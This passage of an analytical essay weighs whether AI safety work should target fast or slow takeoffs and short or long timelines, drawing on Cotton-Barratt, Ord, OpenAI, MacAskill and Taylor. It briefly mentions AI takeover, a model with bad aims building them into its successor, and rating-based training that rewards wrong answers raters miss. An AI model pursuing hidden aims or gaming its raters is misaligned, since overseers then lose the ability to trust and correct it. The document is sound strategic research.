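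A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the 2014 piece's second recommendation. The commenter thought a fast takeoff was worth some exploration but too improbable to be the focus, and suggested concentrating on takeoffs of a few years. Whoever first shaped society's approach to a slow takeoff might also have a lasting influence, the commenter added, and this could matter more than technical preparation for a fast one. Someone, apparently Cotton-Barratt or Ord, replied that the choice depends on how likely each scenario is and on one's leverage in it, meaning the expected impact of one's effort if that scenario happens. The reply also mentioned plans for a more quantitative analysis.

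In the worked case, a fast takeoff would have to be less than 1% likely for low probability alone to sustain the objection. Few people could confidently defend so low a figure. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies, but 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

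The case for research on a fast takeoff is weaker when the alternative is a takeoff of a few years rather than several decades. Suppose a takeoff of a few years has a 50% chance and would bring 1,000 units of safety work, while a fast takeoff would bring 100. Research on the fast takeoff is then the better choice only if that takeoff has more than a 5% chance. Someone who gives takeoffs of a few months a 3% chance could accept all of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's reasoning and still side with the commenter.

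The point about first influence is harder to answer. In the worked case, early work on a slow takeoff is one more unit among 10,000, but some early work may change how people use the other 9,999. A unit of such work has to be worth more than 25 ordinary units to beat a unit of research on fast takeoffs, and it would be if it made the later effort 0.25% more effective. An early safety standard that regulators later adopt might do that, or a research programme that hundreds of people join, but most technical papers probably would not. The objection is therefore a good reason for some people to work on institutions and the direction of the field, but a weaker reason for a technical researcher to switch to problems that matter only in a slow takeoff.

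### Whether success follows an S-curve

In February 2017 another reader asked Cotton-Barratt and Ord whether the recommendation depends on how optimistic one is about solving the safety problem. The reader was thinking of a curve relating the amount of work to the chance of success. If the curve is S-shaped, the first units of work achieve almost nothing, the middle ones achieve a lot, and the last ones add little because success is already likely. If the work done before a fast takeoff falls on the flat part at the bottom, an extra unit adds almost nothing, even when little other work is being done. A slow takeoff might allow enough work to reach the steep part.

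The reply was that this calls for only a modest adjustment. No argument about the problem's difficulty seemed very robust, so it was appropriate to consider a broad range of difficulties. An S-curve was plausible if the horizontal axis showed work on a logarithmic scale, but then an extra unit of work would probably do more good towards the left of the curve than in the middle. Expecting an S-curve on an ordinary scale would require understanding the problem very well and being justifiably confident in that understanding.

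We can test this reply on the worked case by keeping the same probabilities and totals but replacing the flat range of difficulties with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 10,000 units. The chance of success in a slow takeoff is then 50%. The spread in the table is the standard deviation, so the true difficulty has about a two-thirds chance of falling within the range shown.

| Spread, in orders of magnitude | Two-thirds range of difficulty | Chance of success if fast | Value of work on fast relative to slow |
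|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 to 1,000,000 | 16% | 15 |
| 1 | 1,000 to 100,000 | 2.3% | 3.4 |
| 0.79 | 1,600 to 61,000 | 0.6% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3,200 to 32,000 | 0.003% | 0.008 |

With a spread of one order of magnitude, the reply holds up fairly well. Research on fast takeoffs remains the better choice, although its advantage falls substantially, from a factor of 25 to 3.4. An extra unit of work does the most good after only about 50 units, far below the curve's midpoint of 10,000. With a spread of half an order of magnitude, an extra unit does the most good after about 2,700 units. The 100 units done before a fast takeoff fall far short of that, so work on a slow takeoff is about 120 times as valuable.

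We would need to know a lot about the difficulty of making AI safe to narrow it to half an order of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt's 30% test for a problem of unknown difficulty requires a spread of at least 1.3 orders of magnitude here, which gives research on fast takeoffs an advantage of at least 7.6. The recommendation to aim early research at fast takeoffs is therefore reasonably safe for someone who is as uncertain about the difficulty as Cotton-Barratt assumed and thinks the work done in a slow takeoff would have about an even chance of being enough.

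A pessimist may reach the opposite conclusion without claiming to know much more. If the centre of the bell curve moves to 1,000,000 units and the spread stays at one order of magnitude, success has a 2.3% chance in a slow takeoff and almost none in a fast one. Research on the slow takeoff is then about 16 times as valuable. The two become equally valuable when the spread widens to about 1.4 orders of magnitude. The 2017 question was therefore a good one, because people who think the problem is extremely hard should, unless their uncertainty is very wide, focus on scenarios where enough other work will be done to give their own a chance of success.

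Part of the difficulty may also be predictable. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task that combines a problem of unknown difficulty with 1,000 units of routine work. Making AI safe would be like that if every solution needed lengthy testing or new secure hardware. Going from 100 units of work to 101 would then achieve nothing, because small additions would not help until the total was close to 1,000. Early research could still help in a fast takeoff if it found a way to avoid the routine work, or if people did that work in advance.

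## How later writers applied the argument to takeoff speed and timelines

Both of the 2014 recommendations reappear in later writing on AI safety, mostly in works that do not mention Cotton-Barratt and Ord. The more recent versions tend to be more about when AGI will arrive than about how fast takeoff will be afterwards.

### OpenAI's case for reaching AGI soon

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and governments time to understand AI, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. He thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and that AGI developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had hoped for much the same from a slow takeoff, but Altman does not cite them.

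Altman also argued that AGI should come soon, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord had not. In the text reposted as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI consider short timelines with a slow takeoff the "safest quadrant" of the four combinations of timeline and takeoff speed. They think so because coordination seems easier now and because there would be less of a compute overhang, meaning computing power that developers could use for AI but are not yet using. With a large overhang, researchers who discovered how to build AGI could scale up at once instead of having to wait for factories to make more chips.

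The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) sets out this case in more detail. Its two writers did not work at OpenAI and did not fully accept the argument, but they wanted to state it as strongly as they could. They grant that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be safer still, but argue that a slow takeoff becomes less likely the longer AGI takes to arrive. In 2023 only a handful of companies, all of them Western, were at the frontier, and most acknowledged the risks. Later there might be more companies in more countries, and they might be less cautious. A sudden increase in the supply of chips or money, or a moratorium on large training runs, could also create an overhang.

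The argument also requires time during takeoff to be worth more than time before it, and nearsightedness is a good reason to think so. One commenter on the post guessed that a six-month pause now would take away about three months later, because hardware would keep improving while algorithms stood still. On that guess, a pause is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months now. Another commenter thought a month during takeoff was worth ten months now for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's "several times" would also make the pause a net loss. But these are all guesses, and a pause that led to a lasting agreement might lengthen the takeoff too.

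A more basic objection in the comments is that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies have more control over how soon AGI arrives than over what happens next. A commenter who favoured speeding up anyway imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, a fast takeoff is possible and alignment is hard, so speeding up lowers the chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the other, overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, so speeding up raises the chance from 5% to 50%. The average chance rises from 3% to 25%, but this gain depends on the guess of 50%. If speeding up raised the chance in the second world only to 6%, the average would stay at 3%.

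The point about scarce chips looks weaker now than it did in 2023. If one leading company could run millions of AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate, computing power would be plentiful at the start of takeoff, even if no chips had been idle beforehand.

### Proposals to slow takeoff directly

Others have looked for ways to slow takeoff without bringing AGI forward. Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave a talk at Anthropic in September 2023 about the risks of a fast takeoff and what AI companies could do to reduce them. More recently, Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project proposed "Plan A", which Rodriguez and Cox describe as roughly a decade of slower, transparent development instead of the current race. The extra time would go towards solving alignment and preventing a few people from gaining unprecedented power.

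Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026), he considers a ceiling on capabilities, a limit on their yearly increase, and limits on the computing power companies may use to automate AI research. He recognises that unused computing power might accumulate during a moratorium, which is OpenAI's worry about overhang. He replies that governments could also restrict the equipment for making advanced chips, which only a handful of companies produce.

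Ord finds an intelligence explosion from recursive self-improvement credible but doubts it will happen. AI research involves choosing experiments and inventing new architectures as well as writing code, and progress might level off even if AI could do all of it. But he thinks a temporary acceleration would be dangerous too. Capabilities research might speed up more than safety research, and a model with bad aims might build them into its successor. If five years of progress arrived in one year, society could miss the smaller accidents that would otherwise have prompted regulation. A company with a one-year lead might also end up effectively many years ahead. The case for a slower takeoff therefore does not depend on expecting a fast one to last only days or weeks.

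Ord's views on opaque AI seem to have changed since 2014, when he and Cotton-Barratt suggested that a brain-like design might be preferable. Many current models reason in written language that people can read and check. Ord now thinks that making this reasoning unreadable to achieve a meaningful gain in capability could be among the most harmful research ever done. The two positions are compatible, because opacity had some appeal in the brain-like case as something that might hold capabilities back, whereas making current models' reasoning unreadable would increase their capabilities.

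### Neglected problems in a slow takeoff

The second recommendation concerns the speed of takeoff that technical researchers should prepare for. Baumann (2017), in *Strategic implications of AI scenarios*, considered whether technical research was the right choice at all. Baumann expected a slow takeoff to bring large amounts of money and skilled labour into safety. Failures would become costly as industry used AI more widely, so customers or regulators would force companies to prevent them. A small movement could add little to this effort, and might do more good by working on policy or spreading altruistic values among AI researchers.

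Baumann does not name the 2014 piece, but like Cotton-Barratt and Ord, he compares the likely level of concern to that over climate change. He also describes people as "nearsighted" about the future. His advice differs mainly because he thought a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one, while they took no position. Even so, he was only mildly sceptical of technical work, since many experts disagreed with him about how AI would develop.

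He also made an exception for technical questions that other people would neglect even in a slow takeoff. The worked case from the previous section shows how much this can matter. It treats the 10,000 units of safety work in a slow takeoff as if they all went into one problem. Suppose instead that companies spend 9,900 units on faults that customers notice and only 100 on faults that they don't. If fixing the hidden faults matters just as much as solving the whole problem in a fast takeoff, and is equally uncertain in difficulty, an extra unit of work does equal good in either case. A slow takeoff is four times as likely in the example, so research on its hidden faults is four times as valuable:

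(0.8/0.2) × (100/100) = 4.

The original calculation favoured research on fast takeoffs by a factor of 25. With these probabilities, it instead favours research on slow takeoffs for any equally important problem that would receive fewer than 400 of the 10,000 units.

Anyone preparing for a slow takeoff has to predict what companies will leave undone. In a fast takeoff, people worried about catastrophe will probably do most of the relevant research, so they can work on any problem that someone has to solve. In a slow takeoff, a much larger industry will later work on many of the same problems. For example, companies will use AI systems to help check other AI systems because the systems will be at hand, so suggesting this in advance achieves little. Finding out when such checks fail could be very useful.

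Companies would plausibly neglect hidden faults, for example. If they train a system on people's ratings of its answers, the training rewards answers that look good, including some that are wrong in ways the raters miss. Companies have a strong incentive to fix faults that users complain about and much less incentive to look for the rest. But widespread use gives people many chances to notice small failures, which may make them take larger ones seriously. It is unclear how much of industry's work would carry over to more powerful AI. Case-by-case patches that keep a self-driving car safe may not help anyone control an AI system that does research.

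In *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* (2020), KR argued against mostly neglecting slow takeoffs in favour of fast ones, because the benefits of a slow takeoff depend on competent institutions. This objection applies to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's second recommendation, though KR may not have had their piece in mind. KR also expected a slow takeoff to change society so much that many of today's policies and organisations would be irrelevant by the time superhuman AI arrived. That favours doing foundational research and training people who can apply their knowledge to unforeseen circumstances.

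### From takeoff speed to arrival dates

Knowing takeoff speed alone doesn't much help a student decide whether to start a doctorate or a funder decide when to spend. They also need some idea of how many years remain before advanced AI arrives, so much of the recent debate over where to direct effort is about timelines. The usual argument for focusing on early arrival is that it is neglected, as in Cotton-Barratt's 2015 models.

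Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor examine this reasoning in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note. They do not name the 2014 piece, although Cotton-Barratt commented on drafts. They compare how much leverage one has if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each case is.

They expect takeoff to be slower if automation comes later, while OpenAI holds that shorter timelines make a slow takeoff more likely. Both claims could be true, though they seem to conflict, because the first is about what a late arrival indicates and the second is about the effect of delaying AGI. If AGI takes until 2045 because improvements are hard to find, they will probably still be hard to find during takeoff, so a late arrival is a sign of a slow takeoff. Deliberately delaying AGI would not make improvements any harder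 to find, and might let computing power accumulate, which could make takeoff faster. Evidence that AGI is far away would therefore not by itself show that delaying it makes takeoff slower.

MacAskill and Taylor accept that there is a case for aiming safety work at early arrival, because it is more neglected and the risk of AI taking over is higher. But a later arrival gives people more time to improve their understanding and build up resources. The effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years of such growth would multiply its resources by 2.1 to 6. Other people's resources would grow too, so each extra unit of work might achieve less.

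The note's main addition is that the benefit of preventing an AI takeover depends on what happens instead. If a small group of people then seizes power permanently, preventing the takeover achieves much less than if humanity flourishes. MacAskill and Taylor therefore multiply the reduction in takeover risk by the expected value of a future without a takeover. To estimate this value, each guessed the chance of avoiding four further problems, assuming at each step that the world had avoided the earlier ones.

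| Chance of success, given no AI takeover | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| They reflect well and reach fair bargains with others | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
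| Value of the future (product) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

By Taylor's estimates, preventing a takeover is worth about 1.3 times as much in the 2035 case as in the 2027 case (0.27/0.21). By MacAskill's, it is worth about 1.5 times as much (0.068/0.044). MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor about people's values, but this pessimism applies to both dates and largely cancels out of the ratio. Someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would have more leverage in the 2027 case only if they could reduce it there by more than about 1.3 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's.

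These ratios are small compared with the differences in neglect that Cotton-Barratt and Ord had in mind. Dividing the factor of 25 in the worked case by 1.54 still leaves an advantage of about 16. The value of the future is therefore likely to change the decision only when the two cases are similarly neglected, or when someone's resources are much more useful in one of them.

The second condition explains why Forethought gives researchers and funders different advice. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the subject and can start immediately should focus on the earlier dates. Funders who want to reduce takeover risk should focus on dates closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well without time to start organisations and train staff. A slower takeoff might also let them pay for large numbers of AI researchers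 that people can control. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour dates around 2045 for work on making the future better if no takeover happens, since humanity seems more likely to avoid a takeover with more time.

MacAskill and Taylor call several of their numbers "illegible guesses" and say they could easily have reached the opposite ranking on another day. They had expected the future to be more valuable the later AI research was automated, but both ended up with a lower value for 2045 than for 2035. This was largely because they thought China was more likely to dominate by 2045, and that extreme concentration of power was more likely under Chinese dominance. Taylor's four estimates for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 used in the note. Correcting this small error reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from a factor of 1.93 to about 1.75. MacAskill and Taylor say the numbers are less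 important than their conceptual point that the value of the future matters as well as the reduction in risk.

### Ord on hedging too much

In *Broad Timelines*, which does not cite the 2014 piece either, Ord gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. He thinks everyone should have a similarly wide range, because well-informed experts disagree and many are very uncertain themselves. Planning for 2038 alone would be a mistake, just as Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought it a mistake to settle every strategic question by assuming a fast takeoff.

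Ord still supports hedging towards an early arrival, when people will be least prepared. He recommends giving short timelines somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, and thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more of this. But he suspects that people already working on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging and begun to bet on an early arrival. He says he is unsure, because it is hard to know what everyone is working on. In January 2026 he had suggested a related motion in *Propose a debate topic*, that effective altruists give too little weight to longer timelines.

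In 2014 Ord and Cotton-Barratt approved of the safety community's focus on fast takeoffs. Ord's later worry is consistent with that, because hedging becomes less valuable as more people do it. In the worked case, research on fast takeoffs would lose its advantage if enough people followed the 2014 advice to raise the total for a fast takeoff from 100 units to 2,500, while the total for a slow takeoff stayed at 10,000.

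Long projects can also be worth starting even if AI might arrive before they have an effect. Ord estimates that a new book would need about five years to have a real effect, and sees a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He makes the same point about founding organisations and research fields. These areas are also more neglected now than they will be later, and in some cases this advantage outweighs the risk of finishing too late. Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after they accounted for AI timelines.

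None of this conflicts with preparing for a fast takeoff. If AGI arrives in 2040 and takes off within weeks, a research field founded in 2026 has fourteen years to prepare.

Ord would like different people to prepare for different AI arrival dates, so that every plausible date is covered. Delaney agrees in *What timelines to act on*, and suggests that people at leading AI companies and in key government posts focus on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones. This division can make sense even if they all assign the same probabilities to when AI will arrive, because government officials can act this year and students mostly cannot.
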